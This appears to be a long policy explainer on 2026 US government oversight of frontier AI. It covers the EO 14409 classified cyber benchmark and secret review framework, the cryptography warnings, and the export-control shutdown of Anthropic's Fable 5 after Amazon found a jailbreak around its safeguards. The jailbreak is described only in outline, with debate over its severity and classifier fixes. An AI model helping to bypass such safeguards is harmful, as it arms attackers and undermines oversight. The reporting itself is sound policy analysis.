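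CISA's most specific advice for developers on AI agents is in the practices for control incidents that it issued with NIST and NSA in October 2026. A playbook that the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative published in January 2025 describes how AI companies can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities to CISA.

Other joint publications are closer to warnings. On June 22, 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies predicted in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that frontier models would exceed industry's expectations and that advanced hacking abilities would become widely available within months. CyberScoop noted that the agency heads cited no classified sources for these predictions, so readers could not tell whether they were based on secret test results or public evidence.

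On September 8, NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory that concerned developers more directly. It warned of distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. The agencies accused China-based companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, according to NSA's *News & Highlights*. They named six companies (Edwards, 2026, *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns*), so they can evidently be specific in public about a threat to AI companies when they choose to be.

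### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 also gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse for newly discovered software flaws, in consultation with CISA, NSA and the National Cyber Director (Federal Register, 2026). Several companies may now use AI models to scan the same widely used software and find the same flaws. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate scanning, confirm which findings are real and decide which repairs should come first.

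The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, 2026, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, The Record reported in *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and maintainers of open-source software can take part voluntarily. Reports arrive through a new coordination platform, according to *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*.

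The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritize vulnerabilities and to coordinate checks on them. It did not say how many reports had come in, how many flaws had been fixed or how long the repairs took, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how active the clearinghouse is.

The rules for participants are also unclear. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* notes that the order provides no public governance structure, reporting mechanism or independent oversight. A developer deciding whether to submit an unpatched flaw would want to know who will see it and who decides when a software maker asks for more time. A collection of unpatched flaws would also attract spies.

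Even a well-run clearinghouse helps only if recipients can act on its findings. Tonya Ugoretz, a former FBI cybersecurity executive now at PwC, warned in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* that organizations could be flooded with technical findings they lack the staff or context to use. This is a serious concern because companies already leave most catalogued flaws at least partly unfixed.

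CISA has capacity problems of its own, even as its work grows. It began 2025 with about 3,400 employees and lost roughly a third of them within a year, and the administration proposed cutting its funding by about $495 million for fiscal year 2026. CISA has to assess each new CVE-numbered flaw for the June directive, and AI is increasing the number of flaws people find. Executive Order 14409 also directed it to expand access to AI-enabled defensive tools, potentially including covered frontier models, for states, local governments and infrastructure operators.

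The order did not guarantee money for any of this. It directed the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could pay for AI vulnerability detection, and the federal personnel office to expand a hiring pathway for cybersecurity staff. Andersen had suggested in 2025 that agencies could free up money and talent by giving up overlapping security tools.

### The December 2026 statement on cryptography

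On December 2, 2026, CISA, NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use" (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Paypers, a payments news site, noted that the agencies did not name the affected cryptography or give timelines or technical requirements.

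The timing added to the confusion, because two days earlier Anthropic had published theoretical research on lattices, the mathematics behind the government's new post-quantum standards (encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers). Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell whether the agencies' warnings referred to this research. They apparently did not, since Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributes them to separate, unpublished advances at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

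NSA revealed more in guidance it published the same day for national security systems. It told operators to find and remove several encryption methods not approved for those systems, but did not say that anyone had broken them. It also suggested that some older methods with larger keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, could be used temporarily.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared this advice with NSA's standing rules. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web's traffic, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". RSA and a larger curve, P-384, might still be adequate for a while.

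Others offered different hints, several of which Soghoian (2026) collected in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his firm had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one 256-bit curve, P-256, was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of the word. Rob Joyce, formerly of NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. An outsider could not reconcile these accounts without the underlying findings.

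NIST did little to settle the matter. NIST (2026) said in a short statement on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian noted that the statement seemed to cover only the published work. NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring older encryption but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

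Withholding the details for now makes sense, because publishing a working attack before people have upgraded would help attackers. The agencies have not explained what form the secrecy takes. Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy, but a nondisclosure agreement could achieve that without classification. The government could classify the companies' research only if it owned or controlled that research.

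Readers can still act on some of the advice. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* report steps that make sense for most organizations, whichever method turns out to be weak:

- List every place where systems depend on public-key encryption or digital signatures.
- Require post-quantum protection in new purchases, especially for hardware that is hard to update later.
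- Choose systems that can switch to new algorithms easily.
- Isolate and monitor systems that cannot be fixed immediately.

Valsorda would start with the encryption that protects data in transit, because adversaries can record messages now and decrypt them later.

A company can respond without seeing the discoveries themselves. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* says that nobody had disclosed them to the company, which makes the Firefox browser. Its engineers assumed that well-resourced governments might now be able to break at least one widely used system. Firefox already used post-quantum encryption for 52% of the secure connections it started. For the rest, Mozilla decided to favor the elliptic curve P-384 over the 256-bit curves.

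Mozilla could easily make that change in software. A bank or an AI developer with thousands of older devices has a harder choice, because it can't tell which of them to replace first or whether a stopgap is worth the cost. An executive order from June 2026 requires agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum encryption by 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 2031, and everything else by 2035. The December statement doesn't give readers enough information to judge whether those dates are still soon enough. Soghoian fears that organizations will respond by rushing the migration, which could itself take important systems offline.

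## The classified cyber test and the unpublished review framework

Executive Order 14409, the June order that set CISA's deadline for new directives, also called for a classified test of AI models. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to produce the test and a voluntary review framework.

The order is public, but the benchmark and its threshold are classified. The review framework's status is less clear. A White House official called it unclassified in August, but the administration has shown it only to selected companies. In October, the administration refused to release the text, citing exemptions that included one for classified material.

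### What Section 3 assigns to whom

The order divides the work as follows:

| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the benchmark and the framework | The Treasury, NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser, and NIST |
| Determine coverage | NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science and technology adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, others in the Department of War |
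| Choose trusted partners | The developer together with the government | Not specified |

NIST has no stated role in deciding which models are covered, although its center has experience testing them. Its staff may still have done some of the technical work on the benchmark. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order does not make clear which organizations should carry out tasks such as developing the benchmark, or with what resources.

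The wording on NSA's role is slightly ambiguous. Section 3(a) requires the agencies to determine the threshold at which a model should count as covered, and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to NSA's director. Read strictly, that phrase means setting the threshold, but in most accounts it also covers decisions about individual models. The difference matters mainly if the threshold leaves room for judgment. If the threshold is a single score, a model's result would settle whether it is covered.

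The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, regardless of how other agencies assessed it. The agencies must also "maintain" the benchmark, which suggests they can change the tests or the threshold. A developer whose model fell below the threshold couldn't safely assume that a similar model would do so months later.

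Section 3(a) also provides for "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This most naturally means that agencies may share the results of testing a model, but not necessarily the test questions or the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* interpreted the phrase more broadly, to include the threshold. On either reading, the agencies decide what is appropriate. The order sets no deadline or format, so a developer might receive a detailed report, a one-word answer or nothing. It also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a company could not sue under the order to obtain its own results.

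Section 3(b) calls for confidentiality rules when a company gives the government access to a covered model, but it does not state whether those rules would stop agencies from sharing the model's test results with researchers outside the company.

### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

The White House had been ready to sign a nearly identical order in late May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony. Lennett recounted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) that the White House called off the event after overnight pressure from technology figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. Trump said publicly that he did not want to create a "blocker" to the American lead over China.

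The version Trump signed on June 2 mainly changed how long the government could have access to a covered model before its release to trusted partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and the final order allows up to 30. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Sacks calling this a "game changer" that would let companies take part without delaying new models, and notes that 90 days is longer than a product cycle. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, considered the change a very small concession.

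A developer loses little time to a 30-day review if officials examine the model while the developer's staff finish their own safety tests. It loses more if officials want a finished model, or if the 30 days begin only after officials have spent several weeks deciding whether the model is covered.

The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) describes the revision as a move from mandatory to voluntary review. That may be true of some earlier proposal, but the May draft that Lennett quoted already made review voluntary and contained the clause against mandatory licensing that appears in the final order.

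That clause, Section 3(c), was a response to fears of an "FDA for AI", a comparison some officials had used before the May draft to describe the oversight they had in mind. The FDA must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. Sacks, who claimed to have pushed for the clause, said it expressly forbids such a regime. Its wording is narrower than that. It only bars reading Section 3 itself as authority for such a regime, and does not prevent the government from restricting a model under another law.

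The government did that ten days later, when the Commerce Department used export controls in a way that led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such actions make the framework voluntary "in name only". The June action predated the framework and rested on a separate legal authority, so it reveals little about what the framework requires, but it gave every other developer a strong reason to cooperate.

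### One model's path to release

Suppose a company has nearly finished a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it chooses to take part in the review. The order outlines what happens next, but most of the working rules are not public.

| Step | What the order provides | What is not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asks | It can ask the government whether a model under development is covered | How early to ask, and whether officials can begin the process themselves |
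| Agencies test the model | They use the classified benchmark | Who runs the test, on which version of the model, and how long it takes |
| NSA decides | Its director decides after consulting other officials | The threshold, the deadline, and whether the developer receives reasons or can appeal |
| The government gets access | The developer can provide it for up to 30 days | When the period starts, and what agencies may do with the model |
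| Trusted partners get access | The developer and the government choose them together | Who is eligible, how long the choice takes, and who prevails in a disagreement |
| The developer releases the model | Section 3 requires no approval | How long the partner stage lasts, and what officials do if they object |

The order's text allows the government access to a model up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". News reports usually describe the limit as 30 days before public release. If a company plans to admit partners on March 31 and the public on April 14, the order's wording allows government access from March 1, while counting from the public release would allow it only from March 15.

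The 30-day provision applies to covered models, but officials have to test a model to know whether it is covered, and they need some access to test it. The order does not state whether this earlier access counts toward the 30 days. If it doesn't, and testing takes three weeks, the company in the example would have to make its model available on about February 8, more than seven weeks before its partners could use it.

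Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, pointed out that the government has no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for giving its views on trusted partners. Chilson warned that officials could use these gaps to pick winners and losers, but thought the order might still improve on the informal, unpredictable arrangements before it.

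Section 3 does not require the developer to stop when the 30 days run out. The order does not call for a verdict on the model or give officials power to extend the period. Under the order, the company can go ahead on the date it planned, but officials could delay the next stage by continuing to discuss the list of partners without agreeing to it. The company could skip the partner stage and release the model to everyone, but few companies would want to surprise the government that way after what happened to Anthropic in June.

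It is also unclear whether the government has exclusive access to the model during the review. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework, describes the access as exclusive. The order does not use that word, but the phrase "other trusted partners" implies that the government gets access first. If access is exclusive, a developer might have to withhold the model until the review ends from outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR or Britain's AI Security Institute, that might otherwise have tested it at the same time.

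The government's access may also go beyond running the model. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies could face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of their own attempts to make it misbehave. It also warns that collecting these details in federal systems could attract attackers.

Little is publicly known about the threshold. Sacks said that people involved in the discussions had agreed to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Anthropic's Mythos, and not routine updates such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. The order contains no such limit. The distinction is hard to apply even as a guide to the drafters' intentions, because Opus 4.8 was considerably better at hacking than Opus 4.7, according to the post that quotes Sacks.

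Ball was more skeptical. He guessed that officials were classifying the process to hide their failure to agree on anything better than a limit of 10^26 computing operations in training. Developers could easily check such a limit themselves, since they know how much computing they have used. But Ball gave no evidence for his guess, and a limit on computing power would fit poorly with an order that calls for measuring what models can do.

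### Reported contents of the framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the August deadline, Axios reported. On August 3 a White House official said the framework was complete, and the next day administration staff went over it with companies in Washington. The participants included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

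Most of what the public knows about the text comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke anonymously for Axios' *Scoop* on the framework's contents. They described these features:

- Covered models: The framework applies to closed models, whose developers do not let others download them, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It clearly defines neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk".
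- Open models: The framework excludes them and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them once they are released.
- Timing: Officials encouraged companies to share models that are as close as possible to public release, not early versions.
- Handling: Models stay in high-security environments during the review, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does.
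- Reviewers: Officials from several parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge.

The reported definition doesn't quite match the order. Section 3 bases coverage on a model's cyber capabilities, while the framework apparently also requires the model to be closed and refers to national security risks in general. An open model could therefore exceed NSA's threshold and still fall outside the review. This is a large gap if the aim is to prepare for dangerous hacking abilities, because a developer cannot withdraw an open model after people have downloaded it.

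What counts as "state of the art" also changes over time, and a model that led the field in August could be unremarkable by December. The phrase might refer to the best model on the market, the best model in any laboratory or some fixed group of leading models. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out, but a company just behind the leaders cannot tell from public information whether it would be included.

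The preference for testing nearly finished models makes sense because developers often change a model substantially in the last stages of training, and results from an early version may not hold for the released one. But a company may then learn that its model is covered only after it has chosen a launch date. According to Axios, companies wanted clarity early for this reason, and the order refers to models "under development".

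The order and the reports match most closely on handling rules. Section 3(b) calls for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Secure storage and access logs would address several of these. The reports do not cover the rules on use, so it isn't clear whether an agency could, for example, use a model during the 30 days to look for flaws in its own networks.

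They also do not identify the trusted partners. Axios, in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. Britain has the most at stake, since its institute has tested American models before release. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

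These details all date from early August and come from people with an interest in the outcome. Forlini called the text a draft and could not tell whether it was final. Participants at the August meeting raised the idea of holding another event about the text. The administration may have changed the framework since.

### Attempts to obtain the text

The White House has given little explanation for keeping the framework to itself. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official told Axios in August. Nothing in the order requires publication, but the official's remark gives no reason for secrecy. Forlini could not determine whether the administration was worried about national security, wanted to avoid comments from outside experts or had some other motive. The Next Web suggested the best available argument, that publishing the framework might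 reveal to adversaries what the government checks, but noted that the White House had not made this argument publicly.

In September, more than 25 organizations asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter first reported by Semafor. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News reported on it, and on October 13, when Conner's article appeared.

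On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies, and on September 1 it sued to speed up their response. It asked for the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the names of participants and the government's legal basis for the program. It deliberately excluded the classified benchmark and threshold from its requests.

The government replied on October 30. It had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The index of withheld records, which agencies produce so that a court can judge their reasons, lists the document as "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", seven pages long and dated July 31, one day before the deadline.

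The framework covers testing, access, security, intellectual property and trusted partners in only seven pages, so some of the details may be in separate agreements with individual companies. If so, critics would learn less from its publication than they hope.

The government cited three exemptions for the framework:

- Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another law requires or allows agencies to withhold.
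- Exemption 5 covers certain privileged government communications, such as internal deliberations and legal advice.

The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been mistaken, or someone may have classified the text later. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that only some passages are classified, for example because they describe the benchmark, and that the government is relying on the other exemptions for the rest. In that case, the companies that reviewed the framework in August might have seen a version without those passages. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the framework is classified until a court examines the claim or the government explains it.

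The distinction matters to developers, because officials could not show any classified passages to engineers or lawyers who lack clearances.

The withheld records also include a seven-page draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24. According to Bot Mutiny, the index describes the draft as containing a discussion between the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authorities. The administration has not publicly stated its legal basis for the program, and the draft might help explain what the White House thought that basis was.

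By early December 2026, the text of the framework had apparently neither leaked nor been released, and the White House had announced no revision. The framework is easy to confuse with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another voluntary arrangement, which the White House has published and six AI companies signed on September 29. Crowell & Moring's law firm summary *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. On December 3, administration officials met the signatories to set dates for carrying it out. The milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concern auditors, board committees and internal monitoring, not government access to models before release.

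### Testing under the June national security memorandum

NSA also tests whether AI is fit for national security agencies to use. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on June 5, three days after signing the order, covers AI in military and intelligence work. It mainly concerns AI that these agencies adopt for their own use, which must be reliable, secure and controllable. A model could easily pass this kind of test and fail the cyber test, or the reverse, because one with mediocre hacking skills might still be dependable enough for intelligence analysts, while a highly skilled one might be too erratic for them to use.

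The memorandum gave the Secretary of War, acting through NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI for national security. They were to prepare the methods "at appropriate classification levels" for the White House to review before publication, "where appropriate". The memorandum does not mention the classified benchmark, but NSA is responsible for both kinds of testing and may reuse its methods. A public version of the standard methods could therefore give developers some idea of how NSA sets up a test, though it probably wouldn't reveal the score at which a model counts as covered.

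The memorandum also directs NSA's AI Security Center and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft and other threats. These can include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff and running joint red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A developer in such a partnership would gain experience of working with NSA and might get to know its testers. Vetted employees might also find it easier to obtain clearances, but none of this would entitle the company to see the benchmark.

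Two other provisions could affect testing, but little about them is public. One calls for a plan that should include a test range for national security uses of AI, if money is available. The other required a classified annex by September 3. The annex might connect this work to the review of commercial models.

The memorandum also directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". NSA is therefore among the agencies that want to use frontier models quickly, and it also judges which models are powerful enough to need review. This makes the unpublished rules on use especially important to developers, because they determine whether agencies may only examine a model during the 30 days or may also start using it.

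## Models restricted in 2026 under criteria nobody had published

In June 2026, weeks before officials finished the review framework, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, and two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back most of the launch of its new models. Officials had not published the criteria either company had to meet.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

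Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organizations that defend computer systems.

Accounts from Anthropic and two people close to it indicate that the government knew the release was coming. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers on thousands of hours of attempts to defeat Fable's safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios, for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that officials had heard about the release date several times and had not objected. Another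 person close to Anthropic told Reuters, for Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, that the government had approved the deployment.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios. Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative or at the government's request.

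The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much notice the company got. An administration official said colleagues spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Both accounts could be partly true if officials discussed Amazon's findings in the morning without saying how seriously they took them. David Sacks, who was still advising the White House, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or pull the model.

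A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. He prohibited the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, in the United States or abroad, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone, including Americans. Users lost Fable 5 at about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

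### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used it, but the outlet could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

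Anthropic considered the finding minor. By June 12, the government had described its evidence only verbally. Anthropic later reviewed Amazon's report and tried to reproduce the results with other models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it said that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do everything Amazon had shown. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

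Anthropic's comparison is good evidence of what Amazon demonstrated but weaker evidence of what a more determined attacker might have done with the same bypass, which is presumably what worried officials. The government never publicly disclosed a specific threat, so outsiders cannot weigh its concern against Anthropic's tests.

There was also no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, had to be to justify restricting the model. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every jailbreak. It argued that if a single narrow one justified a recall, no developer could release a frontier model. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could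 turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it.

### Nineteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff traveled to Washington that weekend and met officials almost every day. Lutnick held regular calls with the company. Chris Fall, then director of NIST's testing center, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross held technical meetings. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disagreed about how large a role the Treasury should have.

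Personal relations apparently mattered too. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people who said that Amodei stayed in the background while his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, which reduced friction. Officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, but they did not say publicly what that would require.

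On June 18, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick for the criteria. They asked what evidence the department had used, whether it had tested competing models against the same standard, and who would decide when access could resume.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline, so officials evidently cared about who could use a model as well as how well Anthropic had protected it. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown.

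By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. The company also said that researchers at NIST's center had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported their view accurately, it is unclear which standard the old safeguards had failed.

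Lutnick set out the terms in a letter seen by Reuters and summarized in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

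None of these reported terms includes a test score or failure rate that would protect Anthropic from another order. They also make its future cooperation less voluntary than Executive Order 14409 suggests. Anthropic separately promised the government expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for them. Unlike another company, Anthropic might break a promise to the Commerce Department if it declined to offer such access.

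### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the order against Anthropic. In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of partners, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

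OpenAI opened the limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which partners were taking part. News reports described the partners as government-approved, which implies that officials could reject candidates. OpenAI did not say whether they had rejected any.

OpenAI said publicly that it did not want such government involvement to become the "long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework and a repeatable process for later models. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that the company had planned an open launch.

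OpenAI's own standards did not strictly require the preview. The company found that Sol was below the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous capabilities. In OpenAI's tests, Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and built parts of attacks, but did not complete a full attack on its own. OpenAI still said the model's abilities justified a phased release. On ExploitBench, a public hacking test that NIST's center also uses, Sol was competitive with Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview.

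NIST's center ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced that it would release all three models to the public on July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had given it a "green light". A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted."

In *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, Smillie (2026) reported that Altman supported government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not describe them, so other developers couldn't learn much from the case.

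### Releases since August

Altman expected the next model to go through "much smoother", but it is hard to check from public records whether it did. The government has not disclosed which models have gone through the framework since August, or how long each review took. Protect Democracy asked for participants' names in its records request, but the government withheld every document it found.

Outsiders therefore depend on what developers choose to reveal, and Executive Order 14409 does not require them to reveal anything. Even a fairly open company may disclose little. In its June announcement, OpenAI acknowledged the government's request but did not name the partners or publish the government's findings. A launch announcement that does not mention a review is weak evidence that none took place.

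Some releases may also fall outside the framework. Semafor's *View* cites a Politico report that officials would vet only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones. In October, Conner still listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

GPT-5.6 is still the best public guide to how long the process takes, although it predates the framework. Its limited preview lasted 13 days, but the discussions had begun before June 12, so the whole process took at least 27 days.

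### The legal tools and the classified threshold

The government used a legal power against Anthropic and, as far as is publicly known, only persuasion with OpenAI.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal tool | Export license requirement | None known; White House offices made a request |
| When officials restricted access | Three days after release | Before release |
| Reported concern | Bypassed safeguards and foreign military use | Hacking ability similar to that of Mythos |
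| Access during the restriction | No customers at first; approved US organizations for Mythos 5 from June 26 | A small group of partners |
| Public release | July 1, for Fable 5 only | July 9 |
| Known role of the classified threshold | None | None |

Lutnick's June 12 letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department confidentially tell a single company that it needs a license for certain exports. The department does not have to ask for public comment first. It had previously used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China.

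Export controls were an awkward fit. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, but restricted foreign nationals from every country. He also cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used that power before.

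It is also uncertain whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Users send a prompt and receive an answer, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it. The Harvard Law Review essay called the legal backing "novel and uncertain" and mentioned a lawsuit against the directive filed on June 23.

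The classified threshold had no known role in either case. Agencies had until August 1 to set it, and on July 9, the day GPT-5.6 launched, the Congressional Research Service still wrote that agencies had yet to define "covered frontier model". Lutnick's letter of June 26 probably used "the Covered Models" only as a label for the two models under export control, not to indicate that NSA had made a determination, although that phrase and the letter's "certain trusted partners" resemble wording in Executive Order 14409. NSA may have tested the models with an unfinished benchmark, but no official has said so.

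Officials seem to have used Mythos as the standard. The day after the shutdown, one told Axios that other models on the market did not exceed Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Developers could compare their models with Mythos Preview on public tests, but they could not know which tests officials had in mind or how close a score had to be.

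Even a published threshold might not have helped Anthropic much. The benchmark measures a model's hacking abilities, but the June dispute was about whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough to contain them. Anthropic had already described the underlying model as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. It needed to know how strong its safeguards had to be, and Executive Order 14409 does not call for a standard on that.

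### Whether this amounts to licensing

On June 26, the day OpenAI's preview began, the Foundation for American Innovation post *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the administration was running an involuntary preapproval system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. The Center for American Progress gave the fullest version of the argument in August. It conceded that no single step created a licensing system, but argued that together the steps gave the President control over the standards for frontier models, early access to them and the timing of their release.

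Executive Order 14409 does not refute this. Its clause against mandatory licensing applies only to Section 3. Section 5(a) of the Federal Register text leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact. Commerce used one of those powers to impose a license requirement on Anthropic, though only for exports. The term "de facto" is needed only to describe the effect on American users and the request to OpenAI.

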